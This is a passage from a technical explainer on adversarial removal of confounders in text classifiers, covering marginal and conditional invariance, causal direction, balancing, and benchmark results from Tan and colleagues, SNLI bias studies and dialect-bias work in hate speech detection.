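error on S + error on T ≥ ½ (d(Y) − d(h))²

Here d(Y) is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label distributions of the two domains, and d(h) is the distance between their representations. The bound holds when d(Y) is at least as large as d(h). If the two domains are women and men and their representations match perfectly, the bound is about 0.14, much weaker than 0.6. Both results use the same triangle inequality, but converting Jensen–Shannon distances into error rates makes this bound much looser.

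The two domains here must be women and men, not training and use. The overall smoking rate is the same in training and use, so comparing those populations would give a bound of zero.

Zhao and colleagues also show that matching representations can fail even when the label distributions are equal. In their example, the encoder places the positive texts of one domain on top of the negative texts of the other. The representations match perfectly, but any classifier that is right about one domain is wrong about the other. This danger is serious in domain adaptation but smaller for a recorded confounder, because the label loss covers both women and men and would be high if the encoder made this mistake.

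*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) goes further and calls learning invariant representations while minimising source error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. That is a fair criticism of the goal, but training with a moderate λ does not fully reach invariance, so the encoder in the smoking example can keep the cigarette cue.

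An experiment by Zhao and Gordon shows the same gradual trade-off. They predicted from US census records whether people earned at least $50,000, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women, and trained an adversary to detect gender. The strengths below are their equivalent of λ:

| Adversary strength | Gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners | Sum of the two error rates |
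|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 |

Most of the gap disappeared with little increase in error. Raising the strength from 5 to 50 added many errors and hardly reduced the gap further. All the error sums are well above the theoretical minimum (about 0.17 in the last row), so the bound does not explain that last increase.

### What conditional invariance guarantees

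A perfect classifier can satisfy conditional invariance, which the fairness literature calls equalised odds when it applies to predictions. If every prediction equals the label, all smokers get one prediction and all non-smokers get the other, so predictions do not depend on gender within either class.

It also protects against confounding shift under two assumptions: P(Y) stays the same, and so does P(X|Y,Z), the distribution of texts for each combination of label and confounder. Write Ŷ for the prediction and P′ for probabilities in use. For each label y,

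P′(Ŷ|y) = Σ_z P(Ŷ|y,z) P′(z|y) = P(Ŷ|y)

The first step holds because the classifier treats the same texts the same way, so P(Ŷ|y,z) is unchanged. The second holds because, under conditional invariance, P(Ŷ|y,z) is the same for every z, and the weights P′(z|y) sum to 1. The error rate within each class is therefore fixed. The overall error rate is the average of these rates weighted by P(Y), so it is fixed too. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, call this property risk-invariance.

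If P(Y) changes, the error rate within each class stays the same, but the overall error rate changes. A classifier that is wrong about 10% of smokers and 40% of non-smokers has an overall error rate of 25% when half the population smokes and 34% when 20% does.

Marginal invariance gives no such guarantee. The classifier that could identify every smoker but had to mislabel 150 women and 150 men makes mistakes only on women who smoke and men who do not. When the link reverses, these two groups shrink from 400 people each to 100 each, and the error rate drops from 30% to 7.5%. The error rate happens to improve here, but it is not stable. The predictions also stop being independent of gender, since 12.5% of women and 87.5% of men now get the label "smoker". *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) makes the general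 point that an invariant representation is invariant only on a particular dataset.

Conditional invariance also has a limitation, because it requires training data with every combination of label and confounder. In the Canadian parliamentary example, party perfectly matches government status in the training data. Government status (Z) therefore never varies within a party, so every classifier satisfies conditional invariance, even one that detects only who is in government. That classifier would be wrong about everyone after the change of power.

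Protecting against shift also worsens calibration on data like the training data. In the training data, 90% of women who mention cigarettes smoke, compared with 37% of men who mention them. A classifier that relies only on this cue gives both groups the same score, so its scores are badly calibrated for each gender. That is a reasonable sacrifice if the link between gender and smoking may reverse, since the two percentages would then swap. If the link is stable, the worse calibration brings no benefit.

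Petersen and colleagues raise a further objection about differences within a class. Suppose female smokers mention cigarettes less often than male smokers. Cigarette mentions would then be a weaker guide to smoking status for women, and a good classifier's predictions would be less confident for them. Conditional invariance would instead require the encoder to degrade the evidence about men until it was no better than the evidence about women.

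### Counterfactual invariance and the causal direction

The guarantee above assumed that P(X|Y,Z) stays fixed. Whether that is plausible depends on how the text, the label and the confounder came about.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) approaches the question through stress tests, in which a tester edits an irrelevant detail, such as changing "Mexican food" to "Indian food" in a restaurant review, and checks whether the prediction changes. X(z) is the text that would have existed if the confounder Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′. Such a classifier can use only W, the part of the text that Z does not influence.

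Developers can check a statistical independence condition that every counterfactually invariant classifier must satisfy. They can't check counterfactual invariance directly, because nobody can observe how the same person would have written a text if their gender were different. Veitch and colleagues prove that which independence condition applies depends on the causal structure.

In the first case, called the anti-causal direction, the label produces the text. For example, a film critic's rating determines what the critic writes. W is then connected to Z only through the label, so W and Z are independent within each class, and the right condition is conditional invariance.

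Suppose the text determines the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful. Let Z be whether the review is positive. Half of all reviews are well written, half are positive, and the two are unrelated. A badly written negative review has a 10% chance of counting as helpful. Good writing adds 40 percentage points to that chance. Being positive adds another 40, because most positive reviews are about books and book buyers vote generously.

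Writing quality is the evidence the classifier should use. Good writing is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so writing quality satisfies marginal invariance. It does not satisfy conditional invariance, because 64% of helpful positive reviews are well written, compared with 83% of helpful negative ones. This is because negative reviews are less likely than positive ones to be labelled helpful without good writing. An adversary given the label could use writing quality to help predict sentiment, and the encoder would learn to suppress its best evidence.

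The guarantee for conditional invariance also fails here. If negative reviews get the extra 40 points instead, the figures of 64% and 83% swap, so P(X|Y,Z) changes even though people write exactly as before. A classifier that predicts "helpful" for well-written reviews keeps its 30% error rate.

The base-rate bound still applies to this classifier. Positive reviews are helpful 70% of the time and negative ones 30%, so its error rates on the two groups must sum to at least 0.4. But the bound is no longer an argument against marginal invariance, because the extra votes for positive reviews have nothing to do with the writing, and any classifier that predicted them would be relying on the link that may change.

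Finally, the text may determine the label while selection creates the link between label and confounder. If a website archives helpful positive reviews and unhelpful negative ones more often than the rest, its archive will show a correlation between helpfulness and sentiment that is absent from the full set of reviews. Selection by label and confounder does not change the distribution of texts within each combination of the two, so the representation should again be independent of the confounder within each class.

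Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, add two more cases. In one, the confounder distorts the recorded label. Their example is a dataset on reoffending in which race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one. In the other, selection depends on the inputs and the confounder, not on the label. The conditions are:

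| How text and label are related | Why label and confounder are correlated | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|
| Label produces text | Common cause or selection | Prediction independent of Z within each class |
| Text determines label | Common cause | Prediction independent of Z |
| Text determines label | Z distorts the recorded label | Prediction independent of Z |
| Text determines label | Selection by label and Z | Prediction independent of Z within each class |
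| Text determines label | Selection by text and Z | Label independent of Z among texts with the same prediction |

The last condition is a form of calibration, which neither DANN nor CDANN is designed to achieve. The results in all the rows where the text determines the label also depend on the association being "purely spurious", or nearly so, meaning that once W and Z are known, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. Without that assumption, counterfactual invariance can discard useful evidence. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a feature that appears only when both Y and Z equal 1. The feature implies that the label is 1 in any population, but a counterfactually invariant classifier cannot use it, because changing Z would remove it.

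Their experiments suggest that the distinction matters for real text. They fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews with a penalty on the difference between the two groups' predictions, either overall or within each class. The penalty was a direct measure of distance (maximum mean discrepancy), not an adversary, but it had the same two goals. In both tasks Z was whether the star rating was high or low:

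- When the classifier predicted whether a review was about clothing, the product came first and shaped the text. The conditional penalty gave the best accuracy under shift. The marginal penalty made the classifier *more* sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.
- When it predicted whether readers found a review helpful, the text came first. The marginal penalty gave the best accuracy under shift. Without a penalty, the classifier did worse than chance when the link was strongly reversed.

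The same pattern held on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that annotators wrote to fit a given label. The confounder was the presence of words like "not". The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but the marginal one did not help.

Passing such a test of independence does not prove counterfactual invariance. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that for yes-or-no predictions, no set of independences limits how often the prediction would change if Z changed. For example, a classifier could give half the women and half the men a positive prediction but reverse everyone's prediction if their gender were different. Its predictions would be independent of gender, but it would fail every stress test. This matters less for confounding shift, because the calculation for conditional invariance used only the independence within each class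 and the two assumptions about the data.

### Where Tan and colleagues' theory disagrees

Tan and colleagues use this theory to choose conditional invariance as the one goal developers should aim for under provenance shift. According to their Proposition 4, a counterfactually invariant classifier has the same expected loss however P(Y|Z) changes, as long as P(Y) stays fixed. They claim this for both causal directions. When the text determines the label, they also require that the association be purely spurious and that Y(z) = Y(z′), meaning that changing the source of a text would not change its label.

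The added condition conflicts with their own definition of provenance shift, in which the source is a common cause of the text and the label. Fawkes and Evans prove that if changing the source Z never changes the label Y, then Z has no direct effect on Y. This half of the proposition therefore doesn't cover provenance shift, where the source by definition directly affects the label.

It also departs from the theorem it restates. For this case, Veitch and colleagues required that the label and confounder have no common cause, but the replacement condition allows one. In the helpfulness example, editing a review to make it more positive would not turn its readers into book buyers, so its votes would stay the same and Y(z) = Y(z′) holds. Writing quality still fails conditional invariance, with 64% against 83%.

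Tan and colleagues concede part of this in their limitations, where they write that the goal should be marginal invariance when the text determines the label and an unobserved factor influences both label and source. They treat this case as out of scope because, they say, Y(z) ≠ Y(z′). But the unobserved factor does not make the label respond to the source, so the case meets the proposition's stated conditions and contradicts it.

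The proposition is sounder for the case where the label produces the text, but "everything else stays the same" has to be read carefully. If gender influences smoking and smoking influences tweets, then changing someone's gender could change whether they mention cigarettes. Fawkes and Evans show that when everything in the input depends on Z, in almost all discrete models the only counterfactually invariant classifiers are those that give everyone the same prediction. For the classifier to keep using mentions of cigarettes, the counterfactual has to hold smoking status fixed while gender changes.

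Despite these problems, conditional invariance remains a valid goal in the experiments of Tan and colleagues, who create each shift by resampling texts by label and source. This resampling leaves P(X|Y,Z) unchanged, so conditional invariance keeps the error rate the same across their test sets, regardless of causal direction.

No such assurance exists for real shifts. In the Social History Annotation Corpus, annotators labelled each note by reading it, and an algorithm chose most of the training notes based on their text. This looks most like the last row of the table, and if so, neither kind of adversary has quite the right target.

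### Why balancing reconciles the two goals

The conflict between marginal invariance and accuracy comes from unequal base rates, so a developer can remove it by changing the training data. Joint balancing gives each text the weight P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y,Z). In the smoking example, the weight is 0.625 for the 400 women who smoke and the 400 men who don't, and 2.5 for everyone else. Each of the four combinations then counts as 250 people, so half of each gender smokes in the weighted data and the base-rate bound falls to zero.

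Conditional invariance now implies marginal invariance. If predictions depend only on the label, and the label is equally common among women and men, then each prediction is equally common among them too. The cigarette cue satisfies both, since 50% of each gender mentions cigarettes after weighting. The converse does not hold, because a classifier that was right about every woman and wrong about every man would satisfy only marginal invariance. However, the label loss would penalise that classifier heavily.

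Tan and colleagues put equal numbers of texts from each source in every training batch. This balances the confounder but leaves the label rate at 80% in one source and 20% in the other, so if an adversary made the representation fully independent of the source, the classifier's average error would still be at least 30%.

Balancing can also create a conflict. In the helpfulness example, writing quality is unrelated to sentiment before balancing. After joint balancing, about 40% of the positive reviews and 60% of the negative ones are well written, because unhelpful positive reviews and helpful negative ones get more weight. Schrouff and colleagues prove that this can happen when the text determines the label, and they tested it by predicting the helpfulness of Amazon reviews with an artificial confounder. On the original data, a marginal penalty of medium or high strength kept accuracy steady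 as the link between confounder and label changed. On the balanced data, medium strengths made accuracy depend more on that link, and accuracy was lower overall.

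## Does it keep text classifiers accurate when the confounding changes?

Adversarial removal has mostly not kept text classifiers accurate when the confounding changes. In the most direct test so far, a benchmark Tan and colleagues ran with their toolkit, DANN and CDANN did about as well as ordinary training on average when the link between label and confounder reversed. Balancing the training data did clearly better. Older experiments on sentence pairs and abusive tweets found small gains in some cases and losses in others.

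### How the benchmark creates a shift

Tan and colleagues create each shift by sampling from a labelled collection. They draw a training set with a log₁₀ α of −0.6, so that Y=1 for 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of the texts from the other. They then draw test sets with values from −1 to 1. The link between label and source is the same as in training at −0.6 and reversed at 0.6. Every set has equal numbers of each label and equal numbers from each source, so only this link changes.

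They used three collections in which Z is the source of the text:

- **Drug abuse.** The notes come from the Social History Annotation Corpus, and Z is the institution (Washington or Boston).
- **Mortality.** The classifier predicts whether a patient will die in hospital from notes written in the first 48 hours of the stay. All the notes come from MIMIC-III, so Z is the route of admission: the emergency room, or a physician's referral or normal delivery.
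- **Hate speech.** One source is synthetically generated text and the other is posts from a white supremacist forum.

Forcing the link to a chosen strength leaves only 2,162 of the 4,405 drug-abuse notes, 1,697 of the 16,282 mortality notes and 6,996 of the 51,847 hate-speech texts. The classifiers train on 60% of what remains, so the mortality classifier learns from only about 1,000 notes.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with eighteen methods. For each method and collection, they tried sixteen random combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which had the same α as the training data. They then repeated the training with five random seeds, drawing a new sample for each seed and using it for all the methods.

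### Results with three kinds of source

The table shows worst-group accuracy on the reversed test set, with the standard deviation over the five runs. Upsampling repeats texts from the rarer combinations of label and source until all four combinations are equally common, and downsampling discards texts from the more common combinations.

| Method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
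|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.37 ± 0.06 | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.57 |
| DANN | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.52 ± 0.02 | 0.57 |
| CDANN | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 0.45 ± 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.65 |

DANN is within 0.02 of ordinary training on all three collections, less than the variation between runs. CDANN gains 0.04 on drug abuse, matching downsampling, but loses 0.06 on hate speech. Each of these differences is between two and three standard errors. That would be moderately good evidence for a single comparison, but Tan and colleagues compared seventeen methods with ordinary training on three collections, so a few differences of this size would turn up by chance. The safest reading is that CDANN has no dependable effect, even though it aims at the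 kind of invariance they recommend on theoretical grounds.

The three tasks also differ in how much genuine evidence the texts contain. Notes often mention drug use explicitly, so ordinary training already reaches 0.83 after the reversal, leaving little room for improvement. For mortality, a classifier that stops relying on the route of admission has little other evidence to use, and no method reached the 0.5 accuracy that random guessing would give in both sources. The mortality results are therefore better evidence of which methods the shift harms than of which methods work.

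Downsampling does well even though it discards much of the training text. With rates of 20% and 80%, equalising the four combinations removes 60% of the training data, leaving about 500 of the 1,300 drug-abuse notes.

Two methods that match the sources' representations directly, without an adversary, also did poorly, averaging 0.58. Apart from upsampling and downsampling, only two methods averaged 0.60 or more, and both involve some balancing of the data. The toolkit also includes backdoor adjustment, an older remedy for confounding. Tan and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because it was not designed for networks fine-tuned end to end. With default settings, it scored far below ordinary training on drug abuse (0.52) and slightly above it on hate speech (0.53).

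### Results with sex, race and genre

Tan and colleagues repeated all the experiments on three collections in which Z is an attribute other than the source. In the first, the classifier again predicts hospital mortality, and Z is the patient's sex. In the second, it detects toxic comments on online articles, and Z is whether the comment mentions Black people. In the third, MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence implies another, and Z is whether the pair comes from fiction.

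| Method | Mortality, by sex | Toxicity, by mention of Black people | Entailment, by genre | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 0.38 |
| DANN | 0.27 ± 0.02 | 0.45 ± 0.04 | 0.31 ± 0.03 | 0.34 |
| CDANN | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.33 ± 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Upsampling | 0.46 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Downsampling | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.72 ± 0.02 | 0.63 ± 0.00 | 0.62 |

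A classifier that detected only Z would score 0.20 here, like the gender detector after the reversal in the smoking example. Ordinary training does not score much higher than that on mortality and entailment. Compared with ordinary training, DANN is slightly worse on all three tasks, CDANN is slightly better on one, and downsampling is better by 0.21 to 0.27. Downsampling's gains are many times the variation between runs, and it beats ordinary training on all six collections, so its advantage is much better established than any effect of the adversaries.

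A shortage of data doesn't explain the adversaries' results either. Both adversaries did worse than ordinary training on the MultiNLI sample, which is by far the largest, with 62,120 sentence pairs.

### Where the accuracy goes

Worst-group accuracy depends on the score threshold above which the classifier predicts Y=1. Tan and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which does not depend on a threshold. It is high when texts with Y=1 get higher scores than the rest, and random scoring would give about 0.5 on these test sets. They calculate it over all the test texts together, and also separately for each value of Z, averaging the results.

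| Method | Sources: all texts together | Sources: within each source | Attributes: all texts together | Attributes: within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| DANN | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| CDANN | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Downsampling | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Within each group, a classifier trained the ordinary way ranks texts about as well as one trained with downsampling. Almost all its errors come from comparing texts across groups. In the smoking example, such a classifier would correctly score women who mention cigarettes above women who don't, and do the same for men, but it would also raise every woman's score. After the reversal, that increase would put non-smoking women above smoking men.

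Ordinary training therefore preserves the genuine evidence, and the adversary only has to remove what the confounder adds. On the three attribute collections, it removed none of this on average, since the overall figures for DANN and CDANN are the same as for ordinary training or slightly lower. On the three source collections, DANN raised the overall figure from 0.69 to 0.72. This is the best sign in the benchmark that an adversary reduced the confounding, although the change was too small to raise worst-group accuracy.

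Tan and colleagues also observed that texts from different sources remained visibly separate in the representation space, and that methods which match the representations did not easily bring them together. The benchmark therefore tests adversarial training as a procedure, but provides less evidence about how a classifier would perform if the procedure had achieved invariance.

### Predicting the damage in advance

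Developers would like to know how badly a classifier will cope with a shift before they use it, but Tan and colleagues found that accuracy on unshifted data did not predict this for ordinary training. Runs with nearly the same worst-group accuracy on unshifted data had widely different accuracies after the reversal. For some other kinds of shift, models that do better on data like their training data also tend to do better on shifted data. Even using the reversed test set to choose when to stop would not have brought ordinary training close to its accuracy on unshifted data.

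By contrast, log α in the test set predicted worst-group accuracy very well. Linear fits had R² values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on the three source collections, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Much of that fit is a matter of arithmetic. Let π be the share of positive texts in a source, s the classifier's accuracy on those texts, and t its accuracy on the source's negative texts. Then

accuracy in the source = πs + (1 − π)t

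Resampling changes π but not s or t, so accuracy is exactly linear in π. For the source with Z=1, π equals α/(1 + α), which is nearly linear in log α over the range that Tan and colleagues tested.

A developer can therefore draw the whole curve without any shifted data, using only the accuracy in each of the four combinations of label and confounder, measured on held-out data like the training data. For the gender detector, the formula gives the accuracy on women after the reversal as 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 20%. The calculation fails only if the texts within a combination also change, as they may in a real shift.

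The same arithmetic raises a doubt about how the benchmark chose λ. Its groups appear to be the sources, and its validation data had the same link between confounder and label as its training data. On such data the gender detector scores 80% within each gender and the cigarette cue scores 70%, so the selection rule would select the gender detector. An adversary strong enough to remove gender would lower the validation score, so the rule would choose a weaker one.

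Some of the selected settings fit this explanation. On the three attribute collections, the selected λ was below 0.05 in three of six cases: CDANN with sex, and both methods with genre. An adversary that weak barely affects the encoder, so these results show little about what a stronger one would do. Downsampling is less affected by this problem because its training data no longer contains the link.

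This cannot be the whole explanation, because every λ chosen on the source collections was at least 0.8 and the adversaries still brought no consistent benefit. DANN with sex as the confounder had a λ of 4.9 and scored 0.27, against 0.28 for ordinary training. A rule based on all four combinations might have found better settings, but nobody has rerun the benchmark with one.

### What the benchmark leaves open

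The label and the confounder each have only two values throughout, whereas a real project might pool notes from ten hospitals. Tan and colleagues also trained at a single α and tested a reversal in only one direction. They cite earlier clinical work in which results depended on which source had more positive texts, and they recommend simulating shifts in both directions. Keeping labels and sources evenly split isolates the effect of the link between them, but real shifts would usually change those proportions too.

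All the runs used one version of BERT, and a different model might represent the source in a way that is easier or harder to remove. Sixteen searches are also few for an adversary, which has settings for its size, depth, learning rate, number of steps and several penalties in addition to λ. On all three source collections, none of the random alternatives beat DANN's default settings by the validation rule. Downsampling has only the ordinary settings to tune, which is an advantage in the benchmark and would also be one in practice.

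### Earlier tests on sentence pairs

The first large tests of adversaries against misleading cues in text came from natural language inference. In this task, the classifier decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise that a woman is talking on the phone contradicts the hypothesis that she is sleeping.

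In the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), a classifier can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone, because words like "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions. These words act as the confounder, and their link with the label is different in other datasets. Switching datasets is only loosely comparable to confounding shift, because topics, style and even the definitions of the labels also differ.

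Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, trained an adversary against these cues. Nobody had recorded which hypotheses contained them, so there was no Z to predict. Their adversary instead predicted the *label* from the representation of the hypothesis alone. They derived the method by asking how well a model could predict the premise from the label and the hypothesis, a task on which giveaway words are no help. By Bayes' rule,

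log p(premise | label, hypothesis) = log p(label | premise, hypothesis) − log p(label | hypothesis) + log p(premise | hypothesis)

They treated the last term as a constant. Maximising the remaining terms means minimising the label loss minus the loss of a classifier that receives only the hypothesis. This is the encoder's objective L_Y − λL_Z with λ = 1, except that the adversary predicts Y instead of Z. They implemented it with a gradient reversal layer and let the strengths vary.

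The first test of adversarial removal used an artificial task. The premise and hypothesis were single letters, and the premise implied the hypothesis if the letters were the same. In the training data, every implied hypothesis also had an extra letter "c", which was absent from the test data. A model trained without an adversary learned to look for the "c" and scored 50% on the test, no better than guessing. With a strong enough adversary, the score was 100%. As the adversary's strength increased, accuracy jumped from 50% to 100%, with only one setting in between, at 75%. An adversary can clearly work when the misleading cue is simple and another feature predicts the label perfectly.

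The effect was much weaker on real data. Belinkov and colleagues trained on SNLI and tested on twelve other datasets. The adversary improved accuracy on nine of them, by less than two percentage points on eight and by 6.5 points on the ninth, a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events. Accuracy on SNLI's own test set fell by 1.1 points on average. They also chose the adversary's strength separately for each target, using labelled development data from that target, which a developer who does not know what the shift will be does not have.

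Belinkov and colleagues trained a classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone and tested it on the other datasets to see whether the same cues worked there. The cues worked on MultiNLI, where the adversary helped only a little, but were misleading on the dataset with the 6.5-point gain. As with confounding shift, removing a cue improves accuracy where its link with the label changes and reduces accuracy where it does not.

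Stronger adversaries produced larger gains on some target datasets, including 11 points on SICK. But ordinary training had scored only 25.6% on SICK, a task with three possible answers, so accuracy rose from below random guessing to slightly above it.

The worst result was on SNLI-hard, the test most like a pure confounding shift. It is the part of SNLI's test set that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Its sentences come from the same collection as the training data, but the cues in them are misleading. A classifier should do well on it if the adversary has removed the cues. Instead, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 66.3%, and to 63.8% with stronger adversaries. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that SNLI-hard may still contain helpful cues. The adversary may also have removed useful information about the hypothesis along with the cues.

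In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) tested whether the cues were gone by freezing the trained encoder and training a probe, a new classifier that receives only the frozen representation. The probe was nearly as accurate as a classifier trained on the hypotheses from the start, which reaches about 69% accuracy, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. Most of the information was still in the representation, even though the adversary was doing badly by the end of training.

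They also looked at the ten words most typical of contradictions in SNLI. If the adversary had worked as intended, the classifier would have predicted "contradiction" less often for hypotheses containing these words. With the adversary at full strength, it did so for four of the words, but there was no change for three, and it predicted "contradiction" more often for the other three. Overall accuracy on SNLI was 83.6% instead of 84.2%, a small change that reflected the adversary's mild effect on the cues.

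### Would more adversaries help?

In *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) argued that a single adversary was too weak for a representation of 2,048 numbers. They trained up to twenty at once, then used twenty new probes to measure how much bias remained and reported the most accurate. Without an adversary, the best probe predicted the label from the hypothesis 66% of the time. One adversary reduced this to 62%, and twenty reduced it to 53%. The bias was easier to remove from smaller representations. With 256 numbers, one adversary reduced the best probe's accuracy to 44%.

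Better removal went with slightly better accuracy. On SNLI-hard, one adversary raised accuracy by 1.1 points, which could have been chance (p = 0.07), and twenty raised it by 1.6 points (p = 0.015). Over thirteen test sets, including SNLI itself, the average gains were 1.6 points with one adversary and 2.5 with twenty. Two of the sets account for most of those gains, and without them the averages are less than half a point with one adversary and 0.6 with twenty.

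These gains are also smaller than the difference between two research groups' baselines. Stacey and colleagues set up their encoder to match the one Belinkov and colleagues had used, but without an adversary their classifier scored 65.7% on SNLI-hard, compared with 68.0% for the earlier baseline. Even with twenty adversaries, it did not reach 68.0%. The two groups also disagree about whether a single adversary helps or harms accuracy on this test. The p-values show that the gain was repeatable in one laboratory's setup, but not that it would carry over to another's.

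A competing method trains the classifier alongside a hypothesis-only model, so that the classifier learns mainly from what the cues do not explain, and includes no step to remove the cues from the representation. In Stacey and colleagues' comparison, it gained 4.2 points on SNLI-hard, more than twice the gain from twenty adversaries. On ordinary SNLI it lost 3.9 points, while the twenty adversaries gained 0.8. A classifier can evidently rely less on a cue that its representation still contains, and this may be a quicker way to make it robust if the developer can accept lower accuracy on unshifted data.

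### Dialect and abusive language

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used an adversary with an explicit Z, the dialect of a tweet. Annotators are more likely to label a tweet as abusive if it is written in African American English, and classifiers learn to do the same. Xia and colleagues trained an encoder to detect abuse while training an adversary to predict the dialect. Like Kumar and colleagues, they alternated between updating the adversary and updating the encoder, which they trained to make the adversary's predictions uniform. They gave this objective 95% of the weight and abuse detection 5%. No dataset recorded both abuse and dialect, so they inferred the dialect with an existing model.

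They measured how often the classifier labels a harmless tweet in African American English as offensive (the false-positive rate). This is the error rate for one of the four combinations of label and confounder, so it is directly relevant to confounding shift, even though their main test sets had the same link between dialect and label as the training data. If harmless tweets in the dialect became more common, the classifier would make this kind of error more often.

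They trained on two datasets and tested each classifier in two ways, on harmless tweets from the same dataset and on a separate sample of 20,000 tweets by African American users:

| Training data | Test tweets | Ordinary training | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tweets | Same dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| 100,000 tweets | Separate sample | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| 25,000 tweets | Same dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
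| 25,000 tweets | Separate sample | 23.7% | 24.3% |

With the larger training set, the adversary removed about one false positive in seven, but overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. With the smaller set, the false-positive rate rose and accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

Xia and colleagues attribute the second result to the test data. In the smaller dataset, annotators had labelled 97% of the tweets in African American English as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones to test on. An increase of about four percentage points is therefore only two tweets. This is a fair explanation for the third row of the table but not for the fourth, where the sample was large and the adversary still did not help.

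Another possible explanation is that when 97% of tweets in the dialect have the same label, the training data has hardly any examples that separate dialect from abuse. Removing the dialect therefore also removes much of what the encoder has learned about abuse. In the larger dataset the figure was 71%, so there were many more harmless tweets in the dialect to learn from. An adversary may be least useful where the confounding is most severe, although two datasets are too few to establish a rule.

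The separate sample also resembles a confounding shift. Xia and colleagues assumed that all its tweets were harmless, so the share of toxic tweets in the dialect dropped from 71% or 97% to zero. For the classifier trained on the larger dataset, the adversary reduced the false positive rate on these tweets only from 16.4% to 14.3%.

Training for longer did not solve the problem for Xia and colleagues. The adversary's accuracy at detecting the dialect fell by 6 to 10 points on one dataset and 2 to 5 on the other, but accuracy at detecting abuse collapsed after six to eight rounds of training. Unlike Stacey and colleagues, they saw no benefit from using several adversaries. Making the dialect harder to detect did not necessarily lower the false-positive rate.

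### More recent models and tasks

Later experiments have applied adversaries to other models, though usually under a different kind of shift. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT of about the same size, to classify texts from three sources as positive or negative, then tested it on a fourth source that was not in the training data. This is domain generalisation, and the labels in each source were balanced, so there was no link between source and label for an adversary to remove.

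When the new source was a collection of reviews, DANN did well, with an F1 score that differed from its score on the training sources by only 0.018 to 0.025. When the new source was Twitter, the difference was 0.264. RoBERTa without any correction had a difference of 0.271, but this isn't a fair comparison because Harkare and colleagues trained it on one source at a time. The other methods, trained on the same three sources as DANN, all did slightly better on Twitter, with differences of 0.238 to 0.248. Harkare and colleagues suggest that tweets are so unlike reviews that matching the training sources to one another is not enough.

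Adversarial training had a more favourable result in reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score a chatbot's responses. In the experiment in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), the type of prompt was correlated with the user's objective in the training data, so a model could confuse their effects. The encoder learned to stop an adversary from predicting the objective from the representation. Combined with a separate output for each objective, this reduced overfitting and improved performance on examples that did not fit the training pattern. The test resembles confounding shift, but the task is scoring responses rather than classifying texts.

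The recent success of a different method suggests what the adversaries may have lacked. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested invariant risk minimisation, which penalises a classifier for relying on features whose relation to the label varies between parts of the training data. They inserted misleading cues into book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, and reversed the cues in the test data. The method beat ordinary training in all nine experiments, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on unshifted data.

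In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, the same method averaged 0.59, hardly better than the 0.57 of ordinary training. The experiments differ in many ways, including that Grunenwald and colleagues used artificial cues and trained only a single layer on top of a frozen model. They also divided the training data into two parts in which the cue had different strengths. In most of their experiments, the cue agreed with the label 70% of the time in one part and 90% in the other, so the training data contained evidence that the link was unstable. Tan and colleagues' training data was divided by source and had one fixed link, so an adversary trained on it gets no information about which associations will last.

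## Can it work when the confounder has not been labelled?

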